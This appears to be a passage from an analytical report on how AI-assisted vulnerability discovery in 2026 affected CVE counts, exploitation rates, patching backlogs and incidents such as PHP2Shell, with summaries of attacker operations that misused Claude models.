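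Separate evidence supports Garrity's warning. In September he found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Calif and OpenAI also found the same PHP flaw and reported it on the same day. Because of such overlap, the number of distinct flaws is smaller than the sum of everyone's totals. The overlap also suggests that an attacker with a similar model could find the flaws still in Anthropic's queue.

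Removing the duplicates and withdrawals leaves 5,276 ledger entries, which Poireault describes as validated, unique flaws. That description is probably too generous, because most appear to be reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review.

### VulnCheck's count of 442

Garrity's main challenge to Anthropic is his count of 442 credited CVEs as of 9 November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by then. He searched CVE records, notices on the code-hosting site GitHub, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger, and checked advisories by hand. His total is well above the 230 CVEs that Anthropic lists for its open-source scan, so he does not seem to have ignored its successes. In April Anthropic claimed thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, but seven months later the public record contained a few hundred of any severity.

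Anthropic can reply that most of its findings are still unpublished and that many real flaws never receive a CVE. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some ship the fix without one. Others publish only a GitHub advisory. Anthropic counts 503 GitHub advisories from its scan, although a finding can have both a GitHub advisory and a CVE. Credit is also hard to trace. When VulnCheck first searched the CVE catalogue in April, 75 CVEs mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers and only one named Project Glasswing.

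The reply about unpublished findings gets weaker with time. Anthropic's policy follows the industry convention of publishing about 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May, and for those the 90 days ended in August at the latest. Yet by November it counted only 733 CVEs and GitHub advisories and 629 patched flaws for all its findings, including later ones, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. Some maintainers have presumably rejected the reports, and many others have not got round to them.

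The 442 CVEs are a poor measure of how many flaws the models can find and are best treated as a minimum, because the count excludes real flaws still waiting in a queue as well as false ones. The count does show how much of Anthropic's work has reached the public catalogue, which matters to anyone who relies on that catalogue to decide what to patch.

### What one maintainer found

Anthropic's reports to curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, are a small sample that no outside firm has reviewed. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said on 6 November that he had received 45. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of the 34 that the project has published. They accepted six (24%), all of low severity, and decided that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities.

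An earlier batch had similar results. In May, Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl. Three were false, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

The curl result does not disprove the 94.2% rate, because the firms behind that rate had not filtered the 34 reports curl received. Those reports came through OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October, in which maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Curl's maintainers also applied a stricter test, since a firm may count a bug as valid even if it lies outside what the project tries to protect against. But more than 30,000 of Anthropic's candidates have not been through the firms' review either, and curl's experience is some of the little direct evidence about them.

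Curl is only one project, so its rate may not hold elsewhere. As a rough illustration, at curl's rate of 24%, the unreviewed candidates would include about 7,600 real vulnerabilities, compared with nearly 30,000 at the firms' rate. Either total would be more than Anthropic has reported so far. At curl's rate, maintainers would have to read about three false reports for every real one.

Reports from other sources have improved during the year. VulnCheck, which runs a service through which anyone can report a flaw, wrote in May that the flood of AI-assisted submissions had "started as slop" but had become noticeably better over the previous few months (VulnCheck, 2026). Stenberg objects less to the accuracy of AI's findings than one might expect. He said that bugs found by AI can be unusual and difficult to exploit, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’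 Patch Window* (2026).

### The 129,000 flaws and Zhipu's scan

In October, Anthropic said that Project Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This is Anthropic's largest figure and the hardest to check. It gave a separate figure of 5,500 for its open-source scanning from April to October, which is close to the number of findings that outside firms had confirmed. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

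The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic therefore considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That would follow if the other partners had found flaws at a similar rate, but companies with a lot to report may have been more willing to respond. Partners may also differ in what they call a vulnerability. Cloudflare, for example, reported 2,000 "bugs" in May and rated 400 of them high or critical.

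The 129,000 flaws outnumber all the CVEs published worldwide in the first ten months of 2026, so most of them cannot be in the catalogue. This is plausible because the partners were largely searching their own products and systems. Cloud companies often fix a flaw in a running service without requesting a CVE, and their customers don't have to install anything. So even if the 129,000 figure is accurate, it greatly overstates the number of new patches that a water company or a dental practice will have to install.

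In August the Chinese company Zhipu also reported a large count. It said that its model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network software. It rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are the company's own figures, announced at a product launch, and they deserve the same caution as Anthropic's unreviewed candidates. If 24% of them were real, as with curl, the total would be about 580, which is still a large number for one model.

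### How much of the rise in CVEs comes from AI

The CVE catalogue includes flaws from all finders, so it shows the overall change better than any one company's figures. It has grown faster than forecasters expected. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarised a forecast of about 66,000 CVEs for the year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November, which supports an October Reuters report that the company was about to publish research showing that discoveries had doubled in a year.

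Other counts show a similar increase. Google's analysts recorded 5,045 new CVEs in January and 10,740 in August. In October, Talos, the threat-research unit of the network company Cisco, put the increase over the previous year at 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

Estimates of AI's share of vulnerability discoveries depend on the standard of proof. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". But according to The Next Web (2026), VulnCheck used two datasets and could attribute only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI by name in the first half of the year. Even at January's low rate, about 30,000 CVEs would have appeared in those six months, so the traceable share was at most about 3.5%.

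The share of flaws traceable to AI certainly understates its role, because CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery and a researcher who used a model may see no reason to mention it. Indirect evidence suggests a much larger role. By Talos's count, Microsoft issued about 100 advisories a month until June. In July it fixed a record 622 flaws and credited AI discovery for the surge, and in October Talos counted 1,415 advisories. Talos attributes the wider rise to advanced models, including Mythos, working through decades of old code.

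The increase can't all be due to Mythos, since it began before Anthropic announced the model. According to Cyber Daily (2026), people reported four times as many vulnerabilities on GitHub between January and March as in the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting them more than doubled, and no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the total. This suggests that many people had started to search for flaws with whatever AI tools were available.

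Some of the rise has other causes. The forecast that APNIC summarised attributed it partly to expanded cataloguing, as flaws that would once have gone unrecorded now receive a CVE. There is also more software to search, and Google's analysts counted over 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software, much of it new, in the first eight months of 2026. These add to the total whether a person or a model found them. Bressers's claim of a "majority" is plausible given the timing and Microsoft's account, but it is still an expert's estimate.

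Talos expects the surge to peak and then decline, because AI is finding familiar types of mistake in a limited stock of old code and can check new code before release. It compares the surge to the earlier rise in discoveries of format-string flaws, a type of programming mistake that researchers first recognised in 2000. Those discoveries increased until 2005 and then fell. Anthropic's totals show no slowdown yet. Its scan added about 3,100 candidate flaws between late May and early September, and nearly 12,000 in the next two months. Those figures depend on how much code Anthropic scanned and which models it used, so they cannot show how many flaws are left.

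## How many flaws are attacked, and how soon

The number of published flaws roughly doubled in a year, but the number with evidence of attacks grew much more slowly. In the year to October 2025, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into breached organisations. Both findings can be true because the first counts flaws and the second counts breaches. The share of flaws that attackers use can fall just because researchers publish more of them. The time from publication to first attack determines how quickly users need to patch. The number of victims comes closest to measuring harm, and it can depend heavily on a few flaws, since a single flaw can let attackers into hundreds of thousands of computers, as happened in the WannaCry attack.

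### The share of flaws that attackers use

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. That is 10% more than in the previous six months and 15% more than the 432 that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* reported for the first half of 2025. The number of new CVEs grew by 45% in the same six months, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%. It had peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The ratio was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), VulnCheck's summary of the findings.

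This ratio only approximates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw. The 495 include flaws that were already years old and leave out new flaws that attackers have yet to use. When the number of published flaws surges, the ratio drops at once, even if attackers later use the new flaws at the old rate. VulnCheck thinks it is too early to tell whether they will.

Tracking new CVEs for a fixed time gives a fairer figure. Of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, attackers used roughly 200 within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. The 1.4% ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year, so attackers used about 0.6% of them within a month. An organisation whose software had 200 new CVEs in that half-year could expect attackers somewhere to use about one of them within a month of its publication. The number of new CVEs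 had grown by more than half since early 2025, but the number attacked within a month barely changed, which broadly fits the surplus view.

Other counts show a steeper rise. Google's analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds. Talos put the rise in exploited flaws at 37%. Some of the growth began before Mythos Preview existed. Confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed high-severity flaws had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, according to the security company Rapid7 (2026).

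The totals differ partly because each list has its own standard of evidence. VulnCheck puts real, vulnerable servers online as decoys. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers exploit 61 flaws on them, only 12 of which CISA had added to its own list. An organisation that patches only what CISA lists would have missed the other 49. Still, none of the 2026 counts shows exploitation doubling along with disclosure.

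The number of published exploits is a poor substitute for these counts. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, over a fifth of that year's CVEs. Much of the growth in published exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Attackers concentrate on certain kinds of software. A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs behind many websites, and many of these flaws were in WordPress add-ons. Routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of office networks were also frequent targets.

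### How soon the first attack comes

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Taken alone, this looks like strong support for the late-patcher view, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before publication day also fell over the same period, from 29.0% to 23.4%. That is close to the 2024 share of 23.6%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

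| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In six months, attackers began using almost as many flaws one to 31 days after publication as they had in all of 2025. The rate nearly doubled, while new CVEs increased by only about half. Prompt patching makes the most difference in the month after publication. Users who install patches within a few days would have avoided many of these attacks, unlike those who patch every 30 to 60 days. VulnCheck's total for the first 31 days looks steadier because it also includes attacks on or before publication day, which became slightly less frequent.

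The drop in the median exaggerates how much attackers have sped up. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of flaws that were over a year old when attackers first used them. A surge in new CVEs would shrink that share even if attackers worked no faster, because more of the available flaws would be recent. The dates in the table are also those of the first evidence of an attack, so some attacks will have begun earlier.

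Google's analysts describe a similar shift towards n-days. They attribute the 2026 rise in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. Greig reports their suggestion that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and public descriptions of a flaw than to search for an unknown one. The timing fits this explanation, but exploitation dates alone cannot show what tools an attacker used.

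Faster patching can only partly protect against ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because criminals were already using them as zero-days, so the first victims had no patch to install. Prompt patching could still protect anyone the attackers had not yet reached.

### How many breaches begin with a flaw

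Nobody has a complete count of victims, since many organisations never discover or report a breach. The closest long-running measure is Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which combines cases from many contributors. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. The previous year's figure was 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials, mainly passwords, accounted for 13%, after ranking first in every previous year of the 19-year study.

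According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025. That period ended more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon's press release describes AI shortening attacks from months to hours, but Verizon (2026) also states that the data predates the latest models. The increase is evidence that flaws had become a more important way into systems before AI discovery began to grow rapidly, but it cannot show what happened afterwards.

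The share of breaches that start with a flaw also does not measure an organisation's chance of being breached. The 31% could rise because attackers used flaws more often or because they used passwords less often, and the published percentages do not show which. The percentages still weaken one version of the surplus view, because flaws are no longer a minor way in, although other routes account for about two thirds of breaches. A tiny share of all flaws accounts for nearly a third of breaches, so a few dozen more exploited flaws could matter more than tens of thousands of new CVEs that nobody attacks.

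A small organisation that patches its own computers can still become a victim through a flaw in a system that a supplier or other third party runs, which it cannot patch. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, and that such breaches had risen by 60%.

### Two exploited flaws out of 442

These measures can easily mislead, as with Garrity's count of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. By 9 November VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%. The ratio for all CVEs was 1.4%, which seems to suggest that attackers have little interest in the flaws Anthropic finds.

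Two exploited flaws out of 442 are too few to support that conclusion. If each flaw had the same independent probability of being exploited, the 95% confidence interval for that probability would run from about 0.05% to 1.6%. The 1.4% rate for all CVEs falls inside this interval, so chance could account for the difference.

The 1.4% ratio is also a poor comparison because it includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years. Attackers used 0.6% of new CVEs within a month. At that rate, one would expect two or three exploited flaws among the 442, and VulnCheck found two.

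Several things could bias the comparison further:

- **Fixes made before publication.** Anthropic reports flaws privately, so many users can install a patch as soon as the details appear. By contrast, some flaws enter the catalogue only because attackers are already using them. Removing every flaw that attackers used on or before publication day lowers the general ratio from 1.4% to about 1.1%.
- **Short follow-up.** In July VulnCheck counted only 126 published CVEs from Project Glasswing, so most of the 442 had probably been public for less than four months. In the first half of 2026, about 61% of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a month before the first evidence of an attack. More of the 442 may therefore join the list.
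- **Attacks nobody saw.** Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress, were the first to report 90 of the 495 exploited flaws. Few organisations watch as closely for attacks on an obscure component inside a hospital device or an office appliance. Many of Anthropic's findings are in open-source components of that kind, so its true figure may be further above the recorded one than the figure for other flaws.

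The two exploited flaws were in Ghost, a system for publishing websites and newsletters, and Rejetto HTTP File Server, a free program that lets people share files from their own computers. VulnCheck saw attackers use the Ghost flaw against its decoys, but it names no victims for either product. A small publisher or office might well run such software without a security team. It is not known whether attackers broke into any such organisation, or how much harm they did.

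VulnCheck also examined a larger group of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, including many from researchers outside Anthropic. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, in products that included Microsoft Windows and the Linux kernel. The same calculation gives an interval of about 0.7% to 2.2%. VulnCheck sees no evidence in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited. That conclusion is reasonable, but the data cannot rule out a moderate difference. As Markovic reported, AI-found flaws more often let an attacker run code remotely, which should make them more attractive. Researchers may also try harder to establish who found a flaw once attackers have used it, which would raise the 1.3%.

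### Attackers who use AI themselves

These comparisons cover flaws that defenders found and published. If an attacker finds a flaw with AI and uses it quietly, the flaw won't appear on any list until somebody notices. Much of the public evidence about such attackers comes from AI developers, which can see some misuse of their own products but also sell products for defence.

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had identified using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google said that discovering it may have prevented this. The case is evidence of the attacker's ability and intent, but not of damage. Google's full report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described a wider move by attackers from early experiments with AI to its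 "industrial-scale application".

On 16 November, Google published its next major finding, a report on a tool that turned patches into exploits for the flaws they fixed, without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the tool also launched the exploits, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) confirms that the attacks were real.

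This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can remove the need for skilled labour to turn a patch into an attack, as the late-patcher view claims. It does not show how many organisations the attackers breached, or how common such tools are. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the finding alongside Google's own AI defence product, so Google has a commercial reason to stress the danger. However, the finding is consistent with VulnCheck's figures for the first month after publication, and VulnCheck has repeatedly accused others of exaggerating AI risks.

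Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail about victims. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used its Claude models.

| Attackers | Known targets | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Took mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
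| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Took student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency; entered a retailer's systems |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software supplier and thousands of customers of another |
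| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Broke into at least four websites; took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform |

Targets were not necessarily breached, so adding up the middle column does not give the number of breaches. The last column shows that AI-assisted attacks have caused losses, and that one breached supplier can expose far more organisations than the attackers approach directly. Patching would not have protected most of the affected customers.

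The ways attackers got in give some support to both the surplus view and the late-patcher view. Most of the intrusions by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen credentials, so a larger supply of software flaws would not have made much difference to them. Anthropic argues that AI's help across all stages of an attack is a greater danger than the mass production of exploits. But at least some attackers evidently do want new flaws, even though older ways in still work. The Chinese-speaking group used AI to look for them, and one part of that effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The activist's four websites were breached through a previously undocumented WordPress flaw.

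The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, so these cases do not show what an attacker could do with a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the cases as its most notable, and it cannot see attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

In a broader sample of people who misused AI, few seemed able to do serious harm. For its annual report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyse 793 people and groups whom Anthropic had acted against for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The median person or group had sought help with about 15 documented attack techniques, and fewer than 1% were rated high or critical risk.

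### The PHP emergency

Researchers had found the two PHP flaws of October 2026 in AI-assisted audits, and the flaws were a public test of how quickly attackers move. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) confirms that technical details leaked before the official release on 21 October. The company urged organisations running PHP to patch immediately, and many people feared mass exploitation.

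Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit PHP2Shell before the patches came out. The most detailed figures come from *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) by CrowdSec, which sells software that blocks attacks on websites and pools its users' reports of attacks. CrowdSec blocked its first attempt at 10:37 UTC on 21 October, nearly three hours before the CVE entries appeared and almost three and a half hours before PHP's fix. By the time the entries appeared, it had blocked 17 internet addresses.

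The attacks may have begun before those times, because CrowdSec's protection against the flaws had gone live only 24 minutes before the first block. Arghire dates the earliest attempts to 17 October. Either way, even users who patched within minutes of the release had already been exposed for several hours or days.

By the night of Sunday 25 October, CrowdSec had seen 1,187 addresses trying to exploit the flaws, and 771 organisations in 73 countries had blocked such requests. From Friday to Sunday, the number of new addresses held steady at about 130 a day. It would probably have risen if attackers had found a reliable method and begun to share it. CrowdSec reported that there was no mass exploitation and that no public exploit worked reliably on a default PHP installation. The "mass activity" that others had seen after the release therefore seems to have been mostly scanning and failed attempts.

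A successful attack soon followed. On 26 October, Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) reported that attackers had run code on a decoy server belonging to the security researcher Adel Karimi. This showed that somebody had a working exploit, but the attack harmed no customers or patients because the server was a decoy. CISA confirmed the same day that attackers were exploiting the flaws. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US government agencies had until Thursday 29 October to respond.

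The number of victims was still unclear on 27 October. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the feared mass attacks had apparently not happened, as did SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed damage was small, even though both PHP flaws count as exploited before publication, the most worrying category in VulnCheck's breakdown.

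The late-patcher view was therefore right about the speed of the attempts, but the case gives little support to its forecast of more victims. The flaws were hard to exploit, and large hosting companies were warned early. Both probably helped, though the public data don't show how much each contributed. Neither gives lasting protection to people who still haven't patched, because attackers can keep improving an exploit as long as vulnerable servers remain online.

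In November, phpAfterShell, a flaw related to PHP2Shell, gave attackers a new route to the same kind of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

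## Whether fixes are written and installed in time

After someone reports a flaw, maintainers take time to write a patch, and users take more time to install it. The flaw is normally secret during the first delay, so users are at risk only if someone else has also found it. Once the patch is public, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw. Anthropic has published fairly detailed figures on the first delay for the flaws its models found in open-source software. There is much less public data on the second delay, although that is the one that varies between users.

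### How many reported flaws have a patch

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects. Anthropic's dashboard and its ledger of individual findings show very different patch counts for the later date.

| Date of figures | Reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
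|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| 26 August | – | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

*Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) repeated the figure of 629 on 30 November. Both the 629 and the 217 are as of 2 November, so the difference between them does not show that maintainers fixed about 400 flaws in the four weeks between those dates.

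EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the dashboard and the ledger record different stages of the process. On the dashboard, Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. In the ledger, it names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Both seem to cover the same reports, since the ledger's 5,276 entries (excluding duplicates and withdrawals) exceed the 5,087 reports by only 189, which Anthropic had presumably not sent yet. About 400 patched flaws must therefore be in the ledger under some other status, most likely because Anthropic has not yet published their details. Similarly, the dashboard counts 230 CVEs but lists fewer than 100 of them.

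However, normal waiting periods cannot explain the whole gap. Anthropic's policy has been to publish full details about 45 days after a patch. Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September at the latest, so the ledger should have shown at least that many by late October. Either Anthropic publishes later than its policy allows or it does not keep the ledger up to date. Garrity, who noticed the mismatch in September, suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that people had not checked it enough. The better estimate of the number of patches written is still 629, although outsiders can check only a minority of them.

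The programme's fix rate depends heavily on which findings are counted. VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings (0.6%) and called the result "a staggering failure". But maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087, of which 12.4% had a patch. The rate for real flaws is higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and some of those did not describe real flaws. If only 24% of the unreviewed reports were correct, as at curl, about a quarter of the real flaws had a patch.

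Repair is slow even on the more generous figures. If all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later, although some of them were probably duplicates or false reports. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between May and late August and slightly fewer after that. Over the whole period, reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. At 100 a month, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years.

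### What holds maintainers up

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were still within their 90-day disclosure period, so many fixes were probably on the way. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and undercounts them. Third, even Anthropic's "relatively slow pace" of reporting added to the workload of overworked maintainers. Several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

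The first reason is now much weaker because the 90 days for the May reports ended in August. Undercounting may still matter, but nobody has published an estimate of its size. Overload is therefore the most plausible main cause, along with reports that maintainers reject.

Unanswered reports account for only part of the shortfall. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November, so at least 3,000 reports had a reply but no patch. In those cases, maintainers had either decided against a fix or not finished one.

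Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. In May, Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned high- or critical-severity flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of these (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Maintainers can therefore be prioritising sensibly even when the total number of patches is low.

Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out the many flaws that were still unpatched, so in the early months of a programme it is bound to reflect the quick fixes. A flaw that takes a year to fix cannot enter the average until that year is over. PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks after Calif's report to produce the PHP2Shell fixes, even though they treated the work as their top priority.

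The outstanding reports are also spread unevenly. They average between six and seven per project, which many teams could handle, but some projects receive far more at once. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's 45 reports arrived in a single automated email on 5 November, together with 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The others still have to wait for Anthropic's slower, reviewed reports.

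Besides sending reports, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and later set up a fund with $35 million in credits for its models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to check and release it. Most of the money therefore goes towards computing, while maintainers say they are short of time.

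### From a patch to a protected computer

On Anthropic's dashboard, "patched upstream" means that the original project has released a fix. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that users may not have installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The project has fixed it, but, as with Heartbleed, owners of products that contain the library have to wait for each manufacturer's update and then install it. The dashboard's count of 629 patches does not show whether manufacturers have released those updates or owners have installed them.

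CERT-EU puts large organisations' patching cycles at 30 to 60 days, which gives a rough idea of the second delay, the time taken to install a fix. This figure describes ordinary practice among organisations with staff to test patches, so it is probably too optimistic for those without such staff. Lohn and Jackson's older data suggest that many machines stay unpatched for longer, since for half of the flaws only half of machines had been patched after 100 days. Neither source measures how AI discovery has changed installation times in 2026.

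If writing a patch for a serious flaw takes two weeks and a user then takes 30 to 60 days to install it, installation accounts for between two thirds and four fifths of the total delay. Halving the installation time would save 15 to 30 days during which the flaw is public, compared with the week saved by writing the patch twice as fast.

Some attacks move too quickly for either improvement to help much. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into a first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. An organisation that shortens its patching cycle from 60 days to 30 would still be exposed to the first wave of such a campaign, but safer from later ones.

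The number of patches is growing. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The research group Epoch AI limited its analysis to flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, to exclude lower-quality submissions. It concluded that easier discovery had almost certainly caused some of the increase.

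Finding more flaws does not necessarily create proportionately more work for the people who install patches. One Firefox update fixed the 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. The workload depends more on how many products an organisation runs and how often each one needs an update. If suppliers begin to release updates weekly instead of monthly, home users with automatic updates may notice nothing, but a hospital that has to test every update against its other systems will have more testing to do.

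Anthropic advises organisations to patch faster and to use protections that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping logs that help detect intruders. It also asks developers to make updates easier to install and to be more persistent with users who still run vulnerable versions.

### When a backlog stops being stable

Both delays involve a queue, in which findings wait for one of a limited number of people to deal with them. Two papers from 2026 use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study what happens when AI makes findings arrive faster.

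Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models an organisation as a network of connected systems, each with its own supply of undiscovered flaws. New software and configuration mistakes keep adding to that supply. AI multiplies the speed of discovery by some factor, and a fixed share of what it finds needs action. Each system has a limited repair capacity. The backlog stays stable only if

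average number of actionable findings per month < average number of repairs the team can make per month.

If flaws are found faster than they are repaired, the backlog grows. Faghani adds two reasons users become less safe. Overloaded staff get worse at sorting flaws, so dangerous ones wait behind harmless ones. Attackers with AI also build exploits sooner. If a repair takes 45 days and an exploit takes 30, the flaw is exploitable for 15 days. If AI cuts the exploit time tenfold, to 3 days, the flaw is exploitable for 42 days, even though the repair takes no longer.

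Faghani simulated 260 connected systems, with AI making vulnerability discovery up to ten times faster. Backlogs and the number of compromised systems both rose with the speed of discovery. One test compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which means separating parts of a network so that an intruder cannot move easily between them. In this test, discovery was eight times faster and a few central systems had many connections. Faghani writes in the paper's summary that segmentation can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in the published results the risk score was lower with doubled repair (0.66) than with segmentation (0.83). It was 0.62 with both. All the data are artificial, and Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, so they are not estimates of real breaches.

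Cosandal and colleagues add attackers who multiply. In their model, programmers create flaws at a steady average rate, defenders take a random time to find each one, and a team repairs them in the order found. Meanwhile, attackers who discover a flaw attract others to it. The queue is stable if the team can repair flaws faster than programmers create them. The average time from joining the queue to the finished repair is then

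1 / (repairs per month − arrivals per month).

With 20 repairs and 15 arrivals a month, the wait is about six days. With 19 arrivals, it is a month. About a quarter more work makes the wait five times as long, so a team can seem to be keeping up until shortly before it falls behind.

The average number of attacks on each flaw stays finite only if the queue is stable and the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and their spare repair capacity (repairs minus arrivals). Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which AI doubles both attack and defence.

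| Rate | Before AI | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average number of exploits per flaw | 34 | No finite average |

Repair is now fast enough, but discovery has fallen behind the attackers. The average number of attacks per flaw is infinite because a few flaws stay undiscovered for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attacks. Most flaws would still attract only a limited number.

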